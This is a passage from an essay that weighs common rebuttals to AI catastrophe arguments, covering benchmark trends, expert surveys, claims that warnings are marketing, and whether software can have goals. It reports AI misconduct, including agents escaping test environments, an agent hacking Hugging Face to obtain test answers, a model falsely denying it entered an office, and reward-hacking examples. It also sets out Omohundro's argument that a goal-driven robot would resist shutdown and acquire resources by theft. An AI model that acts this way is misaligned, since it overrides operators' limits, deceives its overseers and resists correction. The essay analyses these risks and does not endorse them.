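A more direct argument for a coming stall concerns how companies train models. They first train a model on huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards correct answers. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that progress sped up because companies rapidly raised their spending on the second stage from a low level. Once that spending caught up with spending on the first stage, the extra speed would disappear, leaving the long-term trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been. This was a reasonable suggestion when it was made, around the release of GPT-5, but the slowdown has yet to appear. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. The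 latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

People also expect AI progress to stall because they think models can only recombine what humans have already written. Recent proofs in mathematics make this hard to believe. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation. No training text contained these proofs, because nobody had found them. They show that AI can go beyond what humans already know, though not that it can do every kind of intellectual work, since a proof is unusually easy to check.

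Forecasts of when AI will match human experts still differ by more than a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for automating all work, and about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

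Forecasters have erred in both directions, so their record gives neither side much support. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but the real figure was less than a third of that. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR researcher, describes predictions for 2026 that were made in mid-January. Within weeks, those about software looked much too conservative. A sceptic who cites the first case as evidence that enthusiasts expect too much too soon must also accept the second as evidence that cautious forecasts can be just as wrong.

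### Whether test scores carry over to real work

The best-supported version of this rebuttal is that benchmark scores will tend to rise faster than ability at work where success is vague or takes months to confirm, such as choosing what to research next. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that software can mark automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

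Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and AI's performance inside OpenAI and Google, using data the companies have released. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch index into METR time horizons, using a stricter threshold of 80% success. For the same models, these horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmarks imply a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes for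 real tasks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

The high threshold accounts for some of this. As Naam discusses, real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as described. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 56% of them to reach 50%. Results near 50% are less extreme. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. This suggests a horizon of a few hours at 50% success, perhaps a tenth or a twentieth of the working-week horizon that METR found. The gap is smaller than Naam's but still large.

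In the same data, performance varied widely with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on the training of new models but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished ones. OpenAI had announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both reports can be true, because "well-defined" excludes much of what makes research difficult. Benchmarks also favor well-defined tasks. For example, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks. But the original program defines success, and most real projects have no such reference.

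The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is harder for sceptics to explain away, because it uses real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its result with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, which gives about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

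A freelance project still comes with a clear brief, and the index leaves out jobs that depend on talking to clients or working in a team. Fable 5.2 also fell short of the professional on most projects. Even so, the increase from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months suggests that progress on benchmarks has some effect on paid work. Benchmarks seem to overstate what AI can do in practice, by a factor that varies greatly with the work, but they seem to reflect its rapid improvement accurately.

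### Institutions as a brake on AI

Some people who doubt the more dramatic predictions about AI still expect the technology to improve quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect rapid progress in its capabilities, but argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. AI might speed up the discovery of new drugs, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word was not meant to suggest that AI is unimportant.

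Some researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. To measure it, they have agents attempt long, messy projects, including original AI research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This matters for catastrophe arguments because many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself. If AI cannot choose good problems or recognise good results, the need for people to do so will limit progress, however fast agents write code.

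The argument about institutions is stronger for economic change than for catastrophe. A new drug needs approval from regulators and acceptance by doctors, and either can delay it. Someone who uses AI to attack a power grid doesn't need anyone's approval, and neither does a misaligned system that breaks out of a company's computers. Slow adoption does offer protection against catastrophes that require AI to already be running armies or much of the economy. But competition may lead some organisations to adopt AI much faster than others, and AI companies are likely to be among the fastest.

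Kapoor and colleagues want several kinds of defence against AI's risks, and regard resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected. Someone who cites them to show that AI is overhyped and needs no precautions leaves out this half of their position.

### Low risk because of limited ability

An independent review of Anthropic's models supports the rebuttal's description of current AI. In August 2026 the company published a report arguing that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's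 safeguards or to its efforts to train models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reasoning matters more here than the verdict. A model that is safe because its developers successfully trained it to be safe need not become dangerous as it grows more capable, but one that is safe because it couldn't carry out a harmful plan becomes less safe with each improvement.

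METR's reviews suggest that AI is already automating research and so speeding up its own development, which is a related risk. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on other signs that the model couldn't do such research. By November, METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning, though its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low.

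Newer models had arrived by the time these reviews appeared. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, almost four months after the mid-July date of the models in its report. METR (2026) wrote that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have slightly more than doubled between mid-July and the release. A reassuring conclusion that depends on models' limited ability can therefore be out of date soon after it is published.

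Outsiders can't check the most relevant data on how fast AI is advancing, whether they think it is overhyped or fear runaway progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research, and Newsroom America reports an estimate of perhaps a factor of two. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

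### What the rebuttal assumes

"AI is overhyped" implies "AI will not cause a catastrophe" only if present limits last. Some may last. The methods that worked for code and mathematics have so far not worked for judging research proposals, and nobody knows how to reward a model for good judgement when the result takes years to appear. But most of the limits that people cited in 2025 have since eased considerably. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get bigger. This is only a possibility, but it means that even if progress has been gradual, those abilities could still appear with little warning.

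The rebuttal also tends to assume that a dangerous AI would have to be good at everything. That assumption makes examples of stupid mistakes persuasive, because a system that invents a court case or misjudges a research proposal hardly seems able to threaten anyone. But a person can be brilliant at breaking into computers and hopeless at most other things, and AI abilities are more uneven than people's. Breaking into a computer also has a checkable result, and AI improves fastest at tasks like that. The models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 were still failing at plenty of office work.

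Sceptics can fairly reply that taking control from humanity is about as open-ended as a task can be. It would involve long plans, opponents who react, and no chance to practise, so the weakness at judgement that METR and Kapoor et al. describe is directly relevant. Reliability matters too. If an AI succeeds at each step of a 20-step plan 80% of the time, the whole plan works about 1% of the time (0.8 to the power of 20).

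The calculation assumes that one failure ruins the plan. An AI that can retry a failed step, or run as thousands of copies, has much better odds unless people notice its failures and stop it. The protection that unreliability gives therefore depends partly on whether anyone is watching (see premise 4). Unreliability protects even less against misuse, because a human can supply the judgement the AI lacks and correct its mistakes.

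### What would settle it

A stall in one benchmark would be weak evidence that AI progress has stalled. Scores flatten when models approach the maximum, which researchers call saturation, and harder tests then replace the old ones. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions that became too easy. The best score on its harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 13.4% when the test appeared in early 2025 to 44.7% about a year later.

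Better evidence for the rebuttal would be a plateau across several new tests, lasting a year or more, while companies kept increasing their computing power. If computing power had stopped growing, a slowdown might only mean that investors had stopped paying for bigger models. That would still delay any danger, but progress could resume if the funding did. The tests should include unreleased models, since METR was already evaluating Mythos 5.2 in September, weeks before the public could use it.

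The thresholds below are only rough suggestions, but they show how different the two outcomes would look by the end of 2027.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Would support the rebuttal | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Record of 174, after rising about 14 points a year | A rise of less than 5 points | A rise of 14 points or more |
| METR's time horizon | About a working week | Less than two working weeks | Several months |
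| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Still below 50% | Above 80% |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, at 80% success | About 12 minutes, from Naam's figures | Still under half an hour | A working day |
| Research papers by AI agents | Expert reviewers reject them | They still reject nearly all of them | They accept them about as often as human papers |

The last two rows deserve the most weight because they cover the messy work that the sceptics' case now depends on. If the first three measures kept rising while these two hardly moved, benchmarks would be a poor guide to the abilities a takeover requires. If the last two rose as well, the rebuttal would be left with little more than the claim that companies had exaggerated how soon this would happen.

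## "The warnings are marketing" and "people have always predicted doom"

If AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, they may also exaggerate how dangerous those products are. Many people therefore treat a warning of extinction as advertising. Others dismiss it because people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Both rebuttals are about the people giving the warnings, and AI could be dangerous even if both were right about those people. But most listeners can't judge the technical arguments and have to decide whom to trust, so it is reasonable to ask about motives and track records.

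### Fear as a sales pitch

AI companies need huge investments, and investors will pay more for a technology that seems all-powerful. Warning that AI could kill everyone makes it seem powerful. According to the marketing argument, companies would issue such warnings whether or not the danger was real, so the warnings are no evidence that it is.

Critics call such warnings "criti-hype", a word the historian Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for critics who accept a company's inflated claims but give them a sinister meaning. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for the industry's own exaggerated self-criticism, and suspects that companies call for regulation to burden their rivals with costs. Jones still thinks rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and complains that constant exaggeration makes people stop listening.

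The most defensible version of the marketing argument comes from Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings, and jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. But Serazio grants that the risk may be real and that the people who warn of it may not intend to sell anything. The argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, because a sincere warning can still attract investors.

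In the October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball is more concerned with authority than with money. Ball thinks Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating the myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. When such men call their own work dangerous, journalists assume they know best. Ball objects to this framing more than to any particular probability of catastrophe, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call enthusiasts and doomers "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful.

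Ball is right that building a system doesn't make anyone an expert on whether it could overthrow a society. But the claim that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else doesn't fit the history. Ball's own examples of earlier warnings include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superhuman AI, which would make little sense if they thought it inevitable. Bender and her colleagues have a stronger point about the shared belief in AI's power, but two opposed groups can share a true belief, and whether this one is true depends on the evidence about capabilities.

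On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump called the danger itself a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster", and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Trump and the critics who call the warnings marketing dismiss them for incompatible reasons. Trump blamed a conspiracy against AI and its data centres, so he must think the warnings hurt the industry, whereas the critics think they help it.

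Trump's tone later softened. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed robust regulation, Bloomberg reported. These remarks suggest that he didn't think the danger was completely invented.

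### How much an interested warning is worth

A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that people are more likely to give it when the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance of danger, and that experts would warn of a real danger 90% of the time. If experts with nothing to gain would still warn 10% of the time when there is no danger, their warning is nine times as likely when the danger is real, and it should raise the listener's estimate to about 32%. If experts who want investment would warn 60% of the time when there is no danger, their warning is only one and a half times as likely when the danger is real, and it should raise the estimate to about 7%. If they would warn 90% of the time either way, the estimate should stay at 5%.

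These percentages are invented, but they show the limits of the marketing argument. A motive to warn can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't make the warning false, and the listener still has any other reasons for the 5%. A warning would be evidence of *safety* only if companies warned more often when there was no danger than when there was. Nobody has shown this, though Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

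An executive who says AI is safe also has something to sell, so reassurances deserve as much skepticism as warnings. Companies are usually tempted to play dangers down, as tobacco companies did when they denied for decades that smoking caused cancer.

The weight of a warning also depends on what the person giving it could observe. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) rejects Jacob Coxon's prediction that humanity may be gone by 2030. Coxon is the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, and Marcus accepts that he can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Coxon's statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders are afraid, but much weaker evidence that they are right to be. Evidence that the fear is real counts against the crude form of the marketing argument, which holds that the fear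 is an act.

### Warners with little to gain

The marketing argument is weakest against people who don't work for AI companies, or who gave up a job to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about AI's dangers. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a chance of extinction above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". Yoshua Bengio, who also warns about AI, works at a university. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

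Such people still have interests. Warnings bring attention and sometimes research funding, and former employees may own shares. Insiders may also like to believe that no work is more important than theirs, a motive that Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) emphasises. These motives are much weaker than a stake in a trillion-dollar listing. A bigger problem is that the people giving these warnings have read one another's work and talked to one another for years, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than ten independent discoveries.

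The motives of others are harder to read. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI, then announced his own AI company a few months later. A pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. But Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That would be poor marketing, because it makes people ask why the company is carrying on.

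Warnings can also cost AI companies money. They give politicians a reason to regulate, and a majority of Americans already want AI development to slow down. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation began in the summer, so the September warnings can't have caused it. But companies that talk openly about their dangerous failures give investigators something to ask for, and Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs. A large company might welcome regulation, though, if small rivals couldn't afford to comply. So it matters whether the companies support rules that would restrict the most powerful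 models, which are their own.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If fear sold AI, one might expect people in the industry to encourage that worry. The evidence is indirect, because most of these researchers have nothing to do with publicity, but it doesn't suggest an industry united in spreading alarm.

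Better evidence may be on its way. If the warnings are marketing, they should follow a company's commercial interests, getting louder before it raises money and fading when customers or regulators react badly. Executives should also be less worried in private than in public, which internal emails could show. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose serious risks to its business in its listing documents, and investors can sue if it misleads them. If executives who warn of extinction on television left that risk out of the documents, the omission would strongly support the marketing argument. Including it would be weaker evidence the other way, since lawyers tend to list even remote risks. The marketing argument would be hard to maintain if companies kept repeating their warnings while losing business over them, or gave up profitable products because of them.

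### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys of AI researchers reach many people who have no product to sell. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts offered $50 to researchers who had published at any of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those it reached.

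The results depended on the wording. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance of this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The averages show the same inconsistency, at 16.2% for the first group and 19.4% for the second. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

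Grace and colleagues warn that expertise in AI doesn't make anyone a good forecaster, and later events support them. Their respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. A proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was found with AI in November 2026, only three years after the survey. The researchers underestimated AI's progress, which doesn't suggest that they were prone to hype.

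Other researchers criticised the survey itself in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part because many questions seemed to be written from a doomer's perspective. Some asked people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. But the questions about extinction didn't require this assumption, and a separate question that did also produced a median of 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, objected that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction. This objection is harder to answer, because a probability given without a mechanism measures little more than unease, and nobody can check the reasoning behind it.

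O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, deliberately avoided probabilities and asked researchers for their greatest worry about AI. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers and problems with alignment and control in 4.0%. No single worry dominated, and even malicious use, the most common, appeared in only 10.6%. The 3.4% figure therefore doesn't show that researchers dismiss the risk of extinction, although people often cite it as if it did. The same reasoning would imply that almost nobody in the field cares about privacy (4.0%) or biased algorithms (4.5%).

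The London survey's data is also almost two years older than its March 2026 publication, since the researchers answered in June and July 2024. Its 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the final analysis included only 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. In the smaller survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of 111 experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Only about 10% of the people contacted for that survey responded.

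With response rates this low, the results could be far off if worried researchers were more or less willing to answer than others. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme case of self-selection. They had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and their median answer before it began was around 50%, ten times the figure for researchers on a similar question. Grace and colleagues checked whether non-response had distorted their results and found no large effect, but such checks can't rule one out.

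Support among AI researchers for slowing AI may have grown since 2023, when 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster progress. In a newer survey, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The surveys' questions differ too much for a precise comparison.

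These surveys make it hard to argue that company publicists invented the worry. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. None of the surveys measures the risk itself.

### Predictions of doom that failed

The argument from failed prophecies is that many people have predicted catastrophe, none of their predictions came true, and the warnings about AI are more of the same, so they will probably prove false too. A formula that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century gives a rough idea of how likely that is.

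Laplace's rule of succession applies when someone knows only how often a thing has happened so far. If it has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule starts by treating every possible rate, from never to always, as equally likely, then gives more weight to the rates that fit the record. After 50 false alarms, s is 0 and n is 50, so the next alarm has a 1 in 52 chance, or about 1.9%, of being real. More false alarms would lower the figure but never bring it to zero. The precaution considered earlier was worth taking above a probability of one in a thousand, so it would take about a thousand false alarms to justify ignoring the next one.

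The rule is too crude for 1 in 52 to be an estimate of the risk from AI. Before the first alarm it gives a chance of 1 in 2, which is absurdly high for the end of the world. A common alternative, which gives more initial weight to rates near zero or one, yields 1 in 102 from the same 50 alarms, and a sceptic could reasonably start with a much lower chance than either rule does.

The answer also depends on which past cases count as similar.

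| Comparison class | Record | Laplace's rule for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about the end of the world | 0 of 50 came true (illustrative) | 1 in 52 |
| Centuries of human existence | 0 extinctions in about 3,000 | 1 in 3,002 |
| Years since the atomic bombings of 1945 | 0 nuclear wars in 81 | 1 in 83 |
| Machines more capable than people at everything | 0 cases | 1 in 2 |

Humanity's long survival is reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, which have been around all along, but not about a new technology. The last row may describe the situation best, but the rule has no data there, so it only returns its starting assumption.

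People who use the argument can choose a class of past predictions that suits them. Jones lists predictions such as Bill Gates's in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Musk's that someone would walk on Mars within ten years. These failed promises are a good reason to doubt executives about the speed of progress, but they are little evidence about warnings of harm. Trump compared fears about AI with warnings about climate change, but this weakens his case because the planet has warmed much as climate scientists predicted. Scientists were also right about asbestos and leaded petrol. None of these dangers threatened to kill everyone, so someone who thinks AI warnings resemble those warnings has to explain why the comparison should extend to extinction.

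People have avoided some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. After scientists warned that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is slowly recovering. This warning shouldn't count as a false alarm or as evidence against taking precautions, because acting on it prevented worse damage.

Extinction raises a further difficulty, known as observer selection. Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so everyone who checks the record will find that it has never happened. If 1,000 planets each faced 50 dangers, and each danger had a 10% chance of killing all the inhabitants, about five planets would survive all 50 (0.9 to the power of 50 is roughly 0.005). Their historians would see 50 false alarms and, using Laplace's rule, estimate a 1 in 52 chance that the next danger would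 kill everyone, when the true figure is 1 in 10.

This doesn't prove that the past was dangerous. If the supposed dangers had been harmless, all 1,000 planets would have survived. Philosophers disagree about whether people should therefore treat their own existence as evidence that they live in a safer world. The problem also doesn't arise for disasters that leave survivors, including a permanent loss of control in which people stay alive. Near misses and smaller accidents are therefore more informative than humanity's survival so far.

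It would be fairer to judge the people who warn about AI by their interim predictions. Anyone who said years ago that AI models would break out of test environments deserves some credit for the incidents of summer 2026, while anyone who said that most office workers would have lost their jobs by now should lose some. If the most worried forecasters did consistently worse on such questions than calmer ones, the failed-prophecy argument would be much stronger, because it would rest on the same people's record with the same technology.

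### "It's science fiction"

Trump's post made fun of robots marching into cities, and Ball thinks the industry has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. Stories may well affect what people find frightening or ridiculous. But novelists choose plots because they are exciting, and would have written about rebellious machines whether or not such machines were possible, so a story about an event is not evidence for or against it. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one, but he also wrote about time travel and an invasion from Mars.

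Films can also mislead by making the danger look like an army of robots. Someone who rightly finds that picture silly may think they have answered the loss-of-control argument, which doesn't require robots.

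## "It is only a program, with no wishes and no body"

Even people who never picture robots may find it hard to see how software could threaten anyone. A program has no wishes and can't touch anything. This rebuttal combines four claims:

1. A program does only what people programmed it to do.
2. Only a conscious being can have goals.
3. Only something with goals can cause a catastrophe.
4. Only something with a body can do physical harm.

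People use the first two claims to deny premise 2 of the loss-of-control argument, that some AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human ones. They use the fourth to deny premise 3, that such a system could gain the means to act. The third claim, that an AI without goals is safe, is false as it stands. The 1918 influenza virus had no goals, yet it killed tens of millions of people, and someone could use an AI without goals to design a worse virus. If no AI ever had a goal, the loss-of-control argument would fail, but the dangers of misuse and accidents would remain.

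### How training differs from programming

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program. Banking software refuses a payment larger than the balance because someone wrote an instruction to do so, and if it refuses the wrong payments, a programmer can look for the faulty line. A language model has no such line, because training software sets its billions of numerical weights. Programmers choose the example data and decide which results earn a reward, but nobody chooses the individual weights, and researchers can explain only part of what they do. "It is only a program" is true of the computer, which carries out its arithmetic exactly, but this doesn't tell anyone how the model will behave.

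The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives examples of two ways training can go wrong and lead an agent to do something no programmer told it to do. Sometimes the reward doesn't match what people want. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. In other cases, the agent learns something that earns rewards only under the conditions of its training. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

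Thorstad doubts that such cases reveal much about advanced AI, because the agents in them were very simple, whereas a language model can usually work out what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

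However, a good answer to a hypothetical question is weaker evidence than good behaviour. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always safe. When they controlled the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed these tests to bring out failures, so the rates don't predict ordinary use. Many failures came from misunderstanding the surroundings, but the false denials are harder to explain that way.

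### Doing what it was asked

In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test of its hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get the test answers. Many headlines called the agent "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who disagreed: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought the agent had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant only that the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI intended. Hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

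Woodward and Hobbhahn hardly disagree about what happened. OpenAI chose the agent's aim but not its method, and each emphasises one half of this. If a manager tells a salesperson to win a contract and the salesperson does so by bribing the customer, the instruction doesn't excuse the bribe. The same behaviour can therefore illustrate both the rebuttal and the worry. The loss-of-control argument can hold even if an AI never rebels. It requires only that the AI pursue an assigned task by means that people would have forbidden, and on a much larger scale than in July.

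"It only does what it's told" would be reassuring if instructions ruled out every unacceptable method, or if agents reliably avoided such methods without being told. The incident is limited evidence about whether agents avoid them in ordinary use, because the task was hacking and OpenAI had loosened its usual safeguards. Woodward called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get that far, so he wasn't offering reassurance either.

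### Goals without experience

Much of the disagreement about the second claim comes from the word "goal". A human chess player usually feels things during a game, such as tension before a risky move, and wants to win. The player's moves are also goal-directed, meaning that they tend to lead towards a win and change when the opponent blocks one route to it. Chess programs make goal-directed moves in the same sense and beat the best human players, although as far as anyone knows they experience and desire nothing.

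Catastrophe arguments need only goal-directed behaviour. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes artificial agents roughly as systems that have goals and beliefs about the world and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. This definition doesn't mention experience. Chess programs would still win games if someone proved that no computer can be conscious. Such a proof would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat AI systems but very little for how dangerous the systems are.

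Researchers can also test for goal-directed behaviour without settling anything about consciousness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent that had to find its way to a goal on a grid. The agent's performance varied with the difficulty of the task, but hardly at all with changes unrelated to the goal. The researchers also found something like a map in the model's internal states, with the positions of the agent and the goal. However, irrelevant things that looked like goals distracted the agent. Altering the internal states also didn't reliably change its behaviour, so nobody has yet shown that the agent uses the map to navigate.

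Some critics object even to describing programs as having goals or desires. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that programs have no goals, because people define both the problem and the range of possible solutions. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Gallow, asks why an intelligent system would need desires at all, when so much existing technology does its job without them. These are good reasons not to assume that a clever machine must have human-like motives. But if a system keeps finding new ways around the obstacles to some result, whether that result is "really" its goal makes little practical difference to the people in its way.

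### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

The argument for instrumental goals, which are goals pursued because they help with some other goal, is meant to explain why an AI might harm people although nobody gave it a harmful goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot that exists only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The argument has four steps:

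1. The robot takes whatever actions it expects to lead to the most wins.
2. It can't win any games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent this.
3. Money and computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to get more of both, by theft if necessary.
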